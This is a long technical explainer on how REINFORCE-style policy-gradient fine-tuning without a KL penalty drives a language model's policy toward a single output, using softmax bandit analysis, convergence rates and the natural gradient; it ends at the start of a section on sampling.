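# Why policy-gradient fine-tuning without a KL penalty can drive a policy to a single deterministic output

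## Background: a language model as a policy, and how REINFORCE updates it

Reinforcement learning scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

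Most of this training uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's probabilities directly and can make its outputs less varied. A model that might have answered a given question in thousands of different wordings before training may afterwards give the same answer, word for word, every time. Explaining why requires a few definitions and one update rule.

### The model as a policy

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, after a prompt x:

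π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long responses have small probabilities even when every token is likely. For example, a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.98 has a probability of about 0.018.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is already a policy, with the prompt as the situation. Below, an "output" means one complete response, so "Paris." and "The answer is Paris." are different outputs even though they give the same answer.

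The reward is a single number for a complete output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a separate reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. For mathematics or code, an automatic check can instead supply what is called a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

### Why a whole response can count as one choice

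The simplest problem in reinforcement learning is the bandit, named after the slot machine. It has K arms, each with its own average payout. At every step the learner pulls one arm and sees what that arm paid, but not what the others would have paid. Only what the learner has learned carries over to the next step.

Writing a response involves hundreds of successive token choices, but the reward arrives only once, at the end. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard set-up also has no changing environment, because training draws prompts from a dataset and the response to one prompt does not determine the next. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Back to Basics* that it is more natural to treat the entire response, rather than each token, as a single action. In their RLHF experiments, leaving partial responses out of the formulation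 preserved performance and made training simpler. Before today's chat models, researchers who trained machine-translation systems on user feedback had already treated a full translated sentence as one bandit action, as *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) recounts.

So each possible response is an arm, and generating a response is a pull. For a fixed prompt, this picture describes exactly what earns reward, but it describes less exactly how learning changes the probabilities. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the sentence-level view ignores how the model builds its response token by token. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), which also maps responses to arms, notes that, unlike in a textbook bandit, the number of arms is enormous and the arms are correlated. Two responses that open with the same sentence share token probabilities, and all responses share the network's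 weights, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. The one-step picture fits even less well when a model works through many turns with tools. The bandit is still the right place to begin because it isolates the effect of the update rule from the effects of the network.

### Logits, entropy and KL divergence

In the bandit, the policy stores one adjustable score per output, the logit θ(a). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

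π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(b), with the sum over all outputs b.

A softmax policy depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two outputs, A and B, the policy therefore depends only on the gap θ(A) − θ(B). A gap of 0 gives each output 50%, a gap of 2.20 gives A 90%, and a gap of 4.60 gives A 99%. A's probability approaches 100% as the gap grows but doesn't reach it at any finite gap, so collapse means that one output has nearly all the probability.

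Entropy measures how spread out the policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

A policy's entropy is highest when all outputs are equally likely and zero when one output has all the probability. With natural logarithms, a 50/50 policy has entropy 0.693, a 90/10 policy 0.325 and a 99/1 policy 0.056.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from some other distribution. In fine-tuning, that other distribution is usually the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began:

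KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / ref(a) ).

It is zero when the two assign the same probability to every output. The table below uses a reference model that assigns probability 1/2 to each of A and B.

| Policy (A/B) | Logit gap | Entropy | KL divergence from a 50/50 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Because the reference here is 50/50, the last two columns always add up to 0.693, so lower entropy means greater divergence. This doesn't hold for an uneven reference. If the reference is 90/10 and training turns the policy into 10/90, the entropy is 0.325 before and after, but the KL divergence is 1.76. A different output is now more likely, but the policy is no narrower. Entropy is therefore the quantity to watch for collapse, since the KL divergence measures any change from the reference.

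### The objective and its gradient

Training without a penalty tries to maximise the expected reward. For one prompt, with r(y) as the average reward of output y, this is

J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y),

with the sum over all possible outputs. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, a 90/10 policy has J = 0.9. With many prompts, the objective is the average of J over the prompts.

To climb J, one needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities get differentiated:

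∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

For a language model this sum is hopeless as it stands, because it runs over every text the model could write. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), and therefore ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting gives

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

Every term now carries the weight π(y), so the sum is an average over outputs drawn from the policy. We can estimate it by drawing an output y, observing its reward R, and computing R ∇log π(y). The estimate from a single draw may point in a poor direction, but the average over many draws approaches the true gradient.

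In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named this method REINFORCE. The letters come from the update formula, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", where the nonnegative factor is the step size and the eligibility is ∇log π. Williams proved that if all parameters share the same step size, the average update equals that step size times the gradient of the expected reward. Computing the update doesn't require a model of how rewards are generated.

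### The update rule for a softmax bandit

For the bandit, the gradient of log π has a very simple form. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log π(a) = θ(a) − log Σ exp θ(b). Raising the sampled output's own logit by a small amount therefore raises log π(a) at the rate 1 − π(a). Raising the logit of another output b changes log π(a) at the rate −π(b). If the policy samples output a and receives reward R, REINFORCE makes these changes:

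- the sampled output: θ(a) ← θ(a) + η (1 − π(a)) R
- every other output b: θ(b) ← θ(b) − η π(b) R

The factor η is the step size, also called the learning rate. The changes add up to zero, so the other logits together lose whatever the sampled output's logit gains. *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses this exact rule mathematically.

Suppose the 90/10 policy receives reward 1 for A and reward 0 for B, with η = 1. If the policy draws A, A's logit rises by 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1. The gap between the logits grows from 2.20 to 2.40, and A's probability rises from 90% to about 91.7%. If the policy draws B, the reward is zero and the logits don't change. Since the policy draws A 90% of the time, the gap grows on average by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 per step.

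The same number follows from the exact gradient. Output a's logit rises when the policy samples a, which happens with probability π(a), and falls when the policy samples something else and earns a positive reward. Adding up these cases, each with its probability, gives an average change of

η π(a) ( r(a) − J ).

For A this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09, and for B it is 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.09, so the gap widens by 0.18. The difference r(a) − J is the advantage of output a, its average reward minus the policy's average reward. A baseline is a number, often an average of rewards, that the learner subtracts from R before each update. If it does not depend on the sampled output, it does not affect the average change, though it can alter individual steps a great deal.

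The algorithms that laboratories run on language models build on this rule. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) typically trains an additional model to supply the baseline, and it removes the incentive to change an output's probability further once it has moved by more than a set ratio within a batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps that limit but drops the extra model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and usually divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Lambert writes the core of all these algorithms as one expression, a score for how good the output was times ∇log π. The behavior of that expression in the bandit is therefore relevant to PPO and GRPO, although their extra parts can change the speed and sometimes the outcome.

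### The question

The original recipe for RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β is a coefficient that the developer chooses. This penalty changes which policy is the best one. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial, because optimising against a reward model without it makes the text less coherent. But Lambert reports that KL penalties became less common as developers moved from reward models to verifiable rewards, and that many training set-ups for reasoning models switched them off entirely.

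For a fixed prompt, we ask whether repeated policy-gradient updates with β = 0, starting from the model's probabilities before reinforcement learning, drive the probability of some single output toward 1. If they do, we also want to know which output it is, and how the step size and the rewards affect the outcome and the number of updates needed. Part of the answer has been known for nearly as long as REINFORCE has existed. Williams pointed out that one of its simplest two-action versions, the linear reward-inaction rule, settles on a single deterministic choice with probability 1.

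Collapse in this sense is a property of the policy on a single prompt. Suppose a training set has two equally frequent prompts, one asking for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Japan. A policy that always writes "Paris." to the first and "Tokyo." to the second has collapsed on both, because its entropy on each prompt is zero. The pooled outputs are still split 50/50, with entropy 0.693. If the policy writes "Paris." to both prompts, the pooled entropy is also zero, and its output no longer depends on the prompt. This is a much stronger failure and needs a separate explanation, since a reward that checks the answer would be zero for "Paris." on the second prompt. Ordinary collapse can happen even when the reward is correct. It doesn't reduce accuracy on a question about a capital city, but it makes responses to a request for a poem much less varied.

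## Why the policy with the highest expected reward is a single output

The expected reward J = Σ π(y) r(y) is an average of the outputs' rewards, weighted by the probability the policy gives each output. No policy can therefore have an expected reward higher than the largest reward of any single output.

Suppose output A earns 1, B earns 0.9 and C earns 0.2. A policy that gives each of them a third of the probability has J = 0.7. Dropping C and splitting the probability evenly between A and B raises J to 0.95, and always writing A raises it to 1. To see that this holds in general, write r* for the highest reward and Δ(y) = r* − r(y) for the reward gap of output y. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

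r* − J = Σ π(y) Δ(y).

Every term on the right is zero or positive, so the shortfall is zero only when every output with a positive gap has probability zero. If A is the only output with reward r*, the policy with the highest expected reward assigns A probability 1.

Geometrically, the possible policies over K outputs form a probability simplex, which is a triangle when there are three outputs. Each corner is a policy that always writes the same output, and the points in between are mixtures. Since J is linear in the probabilities, its graph over the triangle is a flat, tilted sheet whose highest point is at a corner. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises J by 0.001 whether A already has 5% or 95%, so there are no diminishing returns that would favor a mixture.

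Decision theorists make the same argument against choosing by coin flip. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) describes a driver at an empty intersection who could ignore the stop sign but worries about a hidden patrol officer. Letting a coin decide has an expected value between those of stopping and driving on, so it can never beat the better of the two. The argument applies only when an action's value doesn't depend on how likely one was to take it. For example, it doesn't apply in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your probabilities before moving, where the even mixture is best. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards meet the condition because a reward model or an answer checker scores a text without regard to its probability. Adding a KL penalty violates it, since the penalty on an output grows as the policy makes that output more likely.

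With many prompts, a policy free to treat each one separately does best with one fixed output for each.

### When several outputs tie

With a verifiable reward, many outputs usually tie for the highest reward. A mathematics problem may have thousands of correct solutions in different wordings, all of which earn 1, and J is then the total probability of writing a correct one. As Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores 1, and so does a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all of them. Every mixture of these two policies also scores 1. If B in the example also earned 1, J would be the same everywhere on the triangle's edge between A and B. A policy that always writes a single output is therefore always among the best, but it is the only best policy when one output earns more than every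 other.

Reward models seldom produce exact ties, because they return a real number. Two paraphrases of one answer might score 0.812 and 0.811. Moving all the probability from the second to the first then raises the expected reward, although the difference wouldn't matter to a reader.

When two outputs have equal rewards, the objective gives a 50/50 policy over them the same score as either output alone. The objective therefore doesn't favor collapse in a tie, and Lochab and colleagues correctly attribute it to the training dynamics. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute collapse to the objective even when rewards are equal. But their proof follows the logits of a softmax policy under continuous gradient ascent, where each output's update contains its own probability as a factor, and that factor comes from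 the way the update climbs the objective.

### Why the logits have no finite stopping point

A softmax policy can't give one output a probability of exactly 1, because that would take an infinite logit gap. If there are two outputs with rewards 1 and 0, the expected reward J equals the probability of the first, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 means widening the gap from 4.60 to 6.91. Each further tenfold reduction in 1 − J requires widening the gap by about 2.30, and widening any finite gap increases J.

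The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Unless all outputs earn the same reward, the average logit change for the best output, η π(a)(r(a) − J), is positive at any finite logits because both π(a) and r(a) − J are positive, so the gradient is never zero. Bhandari and Russo (2019) state more generally in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that, outside degenerate cases, the objective of a softmax policy has no stationary point, and the policy approaches the optimum only as some parameters tend to infinity. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) had to work around the lack of a finite optimum to prove that exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy converges to the best policy in the limit. They also warn that gradients can become vanishingly small near a deterministic policy that is not the best one, so a small gradient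 doesn't show that training has found the best output.

Even when several outputs tie for the highest reward, the objective has no stopping point as long as some other output earns less. Suppose A and B both earn 1 and C earns 0.2. A softmax policy always gives C some probability, and shifting more of it to A and B raises the expected reward. Without a KL penalty, a developer therefore can't use the objective to decide when training is finished.

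### The distribution-collapse claim

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied this argument to language models and called the result distribution collapse. They distinguish a generative model from a policy. Pretraining produces a generative model, which is meant to capture the variety of texts that people write. Reinforcement learning trains the same network as a policy for choosing the best action, so any probability on the second-best text lowers the expected reward. In their words, the reinforcement learning objective "does not care about preserving distributional properties" of the model.

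Korbak and colleagues distinguish collapse from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a faulty reward. When exploration is poor, a policy settles on a mediocre output because it never tries the better ones. They imagine perfect exploration, with training texts drawn uniformly from all possible texts instead of from the model. The best policy still produces only one text, because how the learner gathers its data doesn't change which text has the highest reward. They then suppose that the reward captures human preferences perfectly over every possible text, and the best policy still produces only the highest-scoring one. They add that nobody would want a language model that could write only that text, however good it was.

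The mathematics in both thought experiments is correct when one text is strictly best. When several texts tie for best, their description of the optimum as a "minimal-entropy" model producing a small set of texts is too strong, because a policy spread evenly over a million tied texts has the same expected reward. Their last step, that the single best text is not what we want, is a judgement about what language models are for.

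They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that it degenerates without a KL penalty, while some methods that fit a model to a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a different divergence and gets results comparable to those of KL-penalised training. They therefore credit RLHF's success to distribution matching and read the KL penalty as a form of Bayesian updating. This conclusion is stronger than the collapse argument can support. The argument shows that the expected reward of one output at a time is a bad objective for anyone who wants variety, but it doesn't settle whether to abandon reinforcement learning or to reward something else.

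### Whether one answer is a fault

For some tasks, one answer per prompt may be exactly right. Korbak and colleagues raise this objection themselves, since someone who asks for a translation or a summary arguably wants only the best one. They give two replies.

A full distribution carries information about uncertainty. Larger language models are often well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which they assign 70% probability are correct. This makes them safer to use where mistakes have serious consequences. A collapsed policy gives its answer a probability near 1 whether the answer is well founded or a guess, so the probability no longer indicates how likely the answer is to be correct.

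Their second answer is that some methods need many different samples. In translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding draws a set of candidates and picks the one that agrees best with the rest. In question answering, self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. Both can improve considerably on a model's single most likely output, which is often poor. But a model's most likely output does not necessarily have the highest reward. If the reward were correct and training had reached its maximum, a vote among samples would add nothing. This second answer is persuasive only because real rewards are imperfect and real training stops before the maximum.

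The objection is harder to answer for a model that takes actions. A system choosing which command to run on a server is in the position of Icard's driver, and sometimes running the second-best command only adds a chance of doing worse. People who take this view accept a deterministic policy as the proper goal and think variety belongs in the reward. If a user wants ten different poems, the reward should depend on all ten together.

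Icard makes an important exception to the case against randomness, because a random device provably helps an agent with limited memory. Samples drawn in parallel for one prompt have the same limitation, since none of them can depend on the others. Suppose a user has either answer A or answer B in mind, both equally likely, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. The system may offer two answers and succeeds if either one matches.

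| How the system chooses its two answers | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Always A | 50% |
| Two independent draws from a 50/50 policy | 75% |
| A first, then B, remembering the first | 100% |

The random policy fails only when both draws land on the wrong answer. With memory, the system does better still and needs no randomness.

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of the middle row. They take several equally likely reward functions, each rewarding a different output, and score a group of two or more samples by its best member. The unique best policy then divides its probability evenly among the rewarded outputs. This requires both the uncertain reward and the group score. If the system could offer only one answer, every mixture of A and B would succeed 50% of the time. If the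 reward were certain, a single output would be enough, even under pass@k (the chance that at least one of k samples is correct). A policy that always writes the same correct solution passes every time.

Korbak and colleagues' criticism is therefore strongest for open-ended requests, where a single reward number hides differences in what users want, and weakest where the prompt determines what counts as a good answer and the reward measures it well.

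### Getting from the best policy to a trained one

We can know where the maximum lies without knowing how fast training approaches it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bandit in which the initial policy already gives the best outputs at least a one-in-six chance. Even with exact gradients, the probability of those outputs first falls to nearly zero while the expected reward rises at every step. The gradient then almost disappears, and the number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum grows exponentially in 1/√ε. The bandit was designed to be a bad case, so it doesn't show how often such delays occur.

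When outputs tie for the highest reward, the objective doesn't determine which one the policy collapses onto. In a small simulation that began with equal probabilities, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO collapsed onto whichever correct output happened to be sampled more often.

The evidence from real language models is mixed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models that went through the same three training stages and finds that reinforcement learning made the outputs of one model, Think, more varied in meaning on most tasks. In another, Instruct, the same stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0, in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes while the KL divergence from the reference model rises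 and then fluctuates. The lecture calls this a healthy shape. But a KL curve that levels off doesn't rule out collapse, because the divergence of a policy that always writes output y is finite, at log(1/ref(y)), and the curve would also level off as the policy approached that single output.

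## The bandit with exact gradients: how probability feeds on itself

Two training runs on the same prompt can end differently because they draw different samples. To separate the effect of the update rule from chance, suppose the learner averages over infinitely many samples at every step. The policy then follows the exact gradient, and its path depends only on the rewards and the starting probabilities.

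If the steps are small, we can treat training as continuous and measure time t as the step size multiplied by the number of steps. One unit of time is 10 steps at η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps at η = 0.001. The average update given earlier then becomes

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) ( r(a) − J ).

An output's logit changes at a rate equal to its advantage, r(a) − J, times π(a), the probability that the policy samples it. The logit rises when the advantage is positive and falls when it is negative. An output with an advantage of 0.5 and a probability of 1% has a logit speed of 0.005. One with an advantage of 0.1 and a probability of 20% has a speed of 0.02, four times as fast. A common output can therefore gain probability relative to a rarer one with a higher reward.

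### Two outputs, solved in full

Suppose output A earns Δ more reward than output B, and let p be the probability of A. The expected reward is B's reward plus pΔ, so A's advantage is Δ(1 − p) and B's is −Δp. Each logit changes at a rate equal to its output's probability times its advantage, so A's logit rises at the rate Δp(1 − p) and B's falls at the same rate. The gap between them therefore grows at the rate 2Δp(1 − p).

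This rate goes to zero as p approaches 1. By then the policy samples A almost every time, so the average reward is close to A's, and A is hardly better than average. B is clearly worse than average, but the policy almost never samples it.

Widening the logit gap by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount, so

dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)².

Separating the variables and integrating from a starting probability p₀ gives

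2Δt = F(p) − F(p₀), where F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln( p/(1 − p) ).

With Δ = 0.1 and a policy that starts at 50/50, A reaches 90% after about 66 units of time, 99% after 541 and 99.9% after 5,064. At a step size of 0.1, these times correspond to about 660, 5,400 and 51,000 steps. Doubling Δ halves all these times.

When p is close to 1, the term 1/(1 − p) dominates F, so 1 − p is roughly 1/(2Δt). Each tenfold reduction in B's probability takes about ten times as long as the one before. The shortfall in expected reward, Δ(1 − p), is about 1/(2t), which doesn't depend on Δ. With a larger reward gap, the policy samples B less often, but each sample of B loses more reward, and the two effects cancel.

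Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that resembles this two-armed case. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" or "Bob" with roughly equal probability. Each persona corresponds to an arm, so an arm here is a whole way of responding. When a question was labelled A, Alice answered correctly and Bob refused; when the same question was labelled B, Alice refused and Bob answered. After GRPO training on label A alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B.

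### The 1/t rate in general

The slow finish is not peculiar to two outputs. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, gives a proof of a few lines. Under exact gradient ascent, J rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of [π(a)(r(a) − J)]² over all outputs. Write D for the shortfall r* − J. The best output alone contributes π(a*)²D² to the sum, so D falls at least that fast. If the best output's probability never drops below some number c, then 1/D grows at a rate of at least c², and

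D ≤ 1/(c²t).

A shortfall that shrank in proportion to D would decay exponentially. Here the guaranteed speed is proportional to D², and that produces the 1/t.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved the corresponding theorem for separate steps instead of continuous time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall after t steps is at most a constant divided by c²t, from any starting policy. If all K outputs start equally likely, it is at most 5K²/t. They also proved that the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the two best outputs, so no cleverer analysis could improve on 1/t. (An entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a policy that stays spread out.)

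These bounds are loose. For two outputs with Δ = 0.1, they are about 0.0017/t and 20/t in the long run, while the exact solution gives a shortfall of 1.25/t.

### A good output that starts out rare

The constant c can be very small. Because F is antisymmetric, with F(1 − p) = −F(p), going from 1% to 50% takes exactly as long as going from 50% to 99%. With Δ = 0.1, each takes 541 units of time. A needs 257 units to go from 1% to 2% and 475 to go from 1% to 10%, but only 133 more to reach 90%. On a reward curve, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump, although neither the task nor the algorithm has changed.

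While the output's probability p is small, dp/dt is about 2Δp², and the plateau lasts roughly 1/(2Δp₀). With Δ = 0.1, an output that starts at a probability of one in a million takes about five million units of time to reach 50%.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, trace such plateaus to the fact that the policy generates its own training data. In their bandit, the speed of learning contains the factor p(1 − p) under REINFORCE but only 1 − p under supervised learning, in which the learner sees the correct answer every time. The difference is easy to work out for two outputs with rewards 1 and 0:

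| Probability of the correct output | REINFORCE | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% | 54 units | 2.8 units |
| From 50% to 99% | 54 units | 51 units |

Only REINFORCE is slow at the start, but the two methods are almost equally slow at the end, because both have to move a softmax policy toward probability 1 on a single action.

The same factor skews learning across prompts. Suppose the policy solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time, and each has a single right and a single wrong output. The logit gap grows 25 times as fast on the first problem, although the second has more room for improvement. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) points out that the expected gradient favors prompts the policy already handles well, and that drawing more samples wouldn't correct this. Shared parameters can make the problem worse. When Schaul and colleagues let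 two tasks share a parameter, progress on one could reduce performance on the other, and many runs learned the tasks one after another with a plateau in between.

### When a worse output gets ahead

With two outputs, the better one's probability always rises, but with three or more, the best one's probability can fall. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. The policy starts at 1% A, 5% B and 94% C, so J is about 0.15. A and B both have large advantages, 0.85 and 0.75. But B is five times as likely as A, so its logit rises at a rate of 0.038, compared with 0.009 for A.

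Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, derives a formula that shows when this happens. Leaving out the noise in that analysis, the logit gap between the best output A and another output B changes at the rate

π(B) Δ(B) + ( π(A) − π(B) ) ( r* − J ).

The term with Δ(B) always favors A. The other term favors whichever of A and B is already more likely, and it is largest while the policy as a whole is still bad. In the example, the sum is 0.005 − 0.034, so B's lead over A grows. If A starts at least as likely as every other output, neither term can favor another output over A, so A stays ahead. Theorems that assume equal starting probabilities therefore don't cover this problem, and a pretrained language model never starts with equal probabilities.

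In the solution to the equations for this start, A's probability first grows from 1% to about 3% as C declines, then falls below 0.4% as B takes over. By then J is close to 0.9, A's advantage is only about 0.1, and the policy hardly ever samples A. A overtakes B after roughly 3,000 units. This agrees with Mei and colleagues' simulation, where the policy needed more than 7,000 steps of size 0.4 to leave the wrong corner. When they swapped the starting probabilities of A and B, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 steps.

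The expected reward rises the whole time. B has more than 99% of the probability for most of the plateau, so stopping training there would leave a policy that had collapsed onto the second-best output. With exact gradients the policy eventually shifts to A, but with sampled gradients it may never draw A again.

Barzdukas and colleagues found a change of variables that makes the length of the delay easier to understand. Let v(a) = exp(−θ(a)), so that a small v means a likely output. The difference v(A) − v(B) then shrinks at the rate Δ/Z, where Z is the sum of exp θ over all outputs. If we set the starting logits to the logarithms of the probabilities, v(A) starts at 100 and v(B) at 20. B stays more likely than A until the reward gap Δ = 0.1 has reduced this difference of 80 to zero. For tied outputs, Δ is zero and the difference stays constant, so the ratio between their probabilities changes.

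### How long the delay can get

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy that starts with a small probability x on the best of K outputs can stay trapped near worse ones for on the order of (1/x)^(K − 1) steps. For two outputs this is 1/x, as in the exact solution. For three it is 1/x², so a starting probability of 1% means on the order of 10,000 steps.

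The exponentially long delay in the bandit that Huang and colleagues constructed is consistent with the 1/t theorem. The shortfall eventually falls like 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best outputs reach during training, and in this bandit c is exponentially small. The 1/t rate is therefore little help in predicting how long a particular run will take unless one also knows c.

A uniform start guarantees reasonable speed in the bandit, because the bound is then 5K²/t, but not in problems with many successive decisions. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of situations with delayed rewards and at most three actions in each, where learning is slow even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. Learning the right action in one situation depends on having learned it in earlier ones, and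 the time needed is at least the time needed two situations earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one situation took 100 steps, the situations two, four and six places later would take at least 1,000, about 32,000 and about 5.6 million. The total time grows exponentially with the number of situations, and can grow faster.

Li and colleagues' result concerns long tasks with delayed consequences, so it doesn't apply to a single response treated as one choice. Their setting is closer to that of a model using tools over many turns, but they designed the chain to be hard, so the result doesn't predict what will happen on typical tasks.

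### The natural gradient and the replicator equation

Much of the slowness comes from measuring steps in logits. Near a corner of the triangle of policies, even a large change in the logits barely alters the probabilities. The natural policy gradient instead measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities. To do this, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix.

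For a softmax bandit the result is remarkably simple. As Barzdukas and colleagues show, the ordinary gradient is the Fisher matrix times the list of rewards, so the matrix cancels and leaves

dθ(a)/dt = r(a),

up to a constant that is the same for every logit and has no effect on the policy. The factor π(a) has disappeared. The logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π(b) now moves at the constant rate r(a) − r(b), however rare the two outputs are. In terms of probabilities,

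dπ(a)/dt = π(a) ( r(a) − J ).

Biologists call this the replicator equation. It describes a population in which each type grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its fitness exceeds the average.

For two outputs with Δ = 0.1, the times compare as follows:

| Probability of the better output | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.0001% to 50% | about 5 million | 138 |
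| From 1% to 50% | 541 | 46 |
| From 50% to 90% | 66 | 22 |
| From 50% to 99% | 541 | 46 |
| From 50% to 99.9% | 5,064 | 69 |

The absolute numbers in the two columns aren't strictly comparable, because each method can use its own step size, so the pattern within each column matters more. Under the natural gradient, each further tenfold reduction in the worse output's probability takes about 23 units of time, so the policy concentrates exponentially fast. In Mei and colleagues' example with three outputs, A would overtake B after 16 units instead of 3,000.

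The natural gradient therefore does not prevent collapse. With it, the policy reaches the single best output sooner and is much less likely to linger on a worse one first.

Probability feeds on itself under both rules, but more strongly under the ordinary gradient. In the replicator equation, a rare output with a steady advantage grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, while under the ordinary gradient that percentage rises with the output's probability. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the ordinary gradient as a replicator equation in which the fitness of output a is π(a)(r(a) − J) instead of r(a), so a common output with above-average reward is fitter than a rare one with the same reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, finds a similar equation among correct responses, in which each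 response's fitness is its own share of the probability.

Sinha and colleagues conflate the ordinary gradient with the natural gradient. They state in their abstract that the log-probability ratio between two outcomes moves linearly in the reward difference, so that the ratio diverges exponentially. That is true of the natural gradient, but their theorem is about the ordinary gradient, under which the log-ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two outputs' values of π(a)(r(a) − J). In the two-output bandit, the ratio p/(1 − p) eventually grows in proportion to time, not exponentially. The policy still collapses when one output is best, but it takes much longer than the abstract suggests.

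The extra factor also makes the ordinary gradient slow to adapt when rewards change. Hennes and colleagues tested this in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both show the same side of a coin. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They compared the ordinary gradient with Hedge, a step-by-step version of the replicator rule, and let both see the reward of every action, so sampling played no part. Hedge's total loss relative to the best fixed choice stayed nearly constant however long the game was. The ordinary gradient's relative loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and it grew in proportion to the number of rounds after they added a third action that always lost.

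Language-model training doesn't follow either rule exactly. Li and colleagues describe the natural gradient as the basis of PPO, but PPO takes ordinary gradient steps on a modified objective. Reusing samples also brings the ordinary gradient closer to the replicator equation. Wang and colleagues study a version of REINFORCE that samples from a fixed copy of the policy for many steps before updating the copy. If the rewards are positive and each round runs to completion, each output's new probability is its old one multiplied by its reward and divided by J. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, each round multiplies the ratio between A and B by 1.11, and A climbs from 1% to 50% in 44 rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that when the best output starts at a small probability x, rounds of about 1/x steps avoid the long detour, and the policy gets close to the optimum in on the order of (1/x) log(1/x) steps.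 With any fixed number of steps per round, the final approach still follows the 1/t law.

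## Learning from samples: how chance and the baseline move the policy

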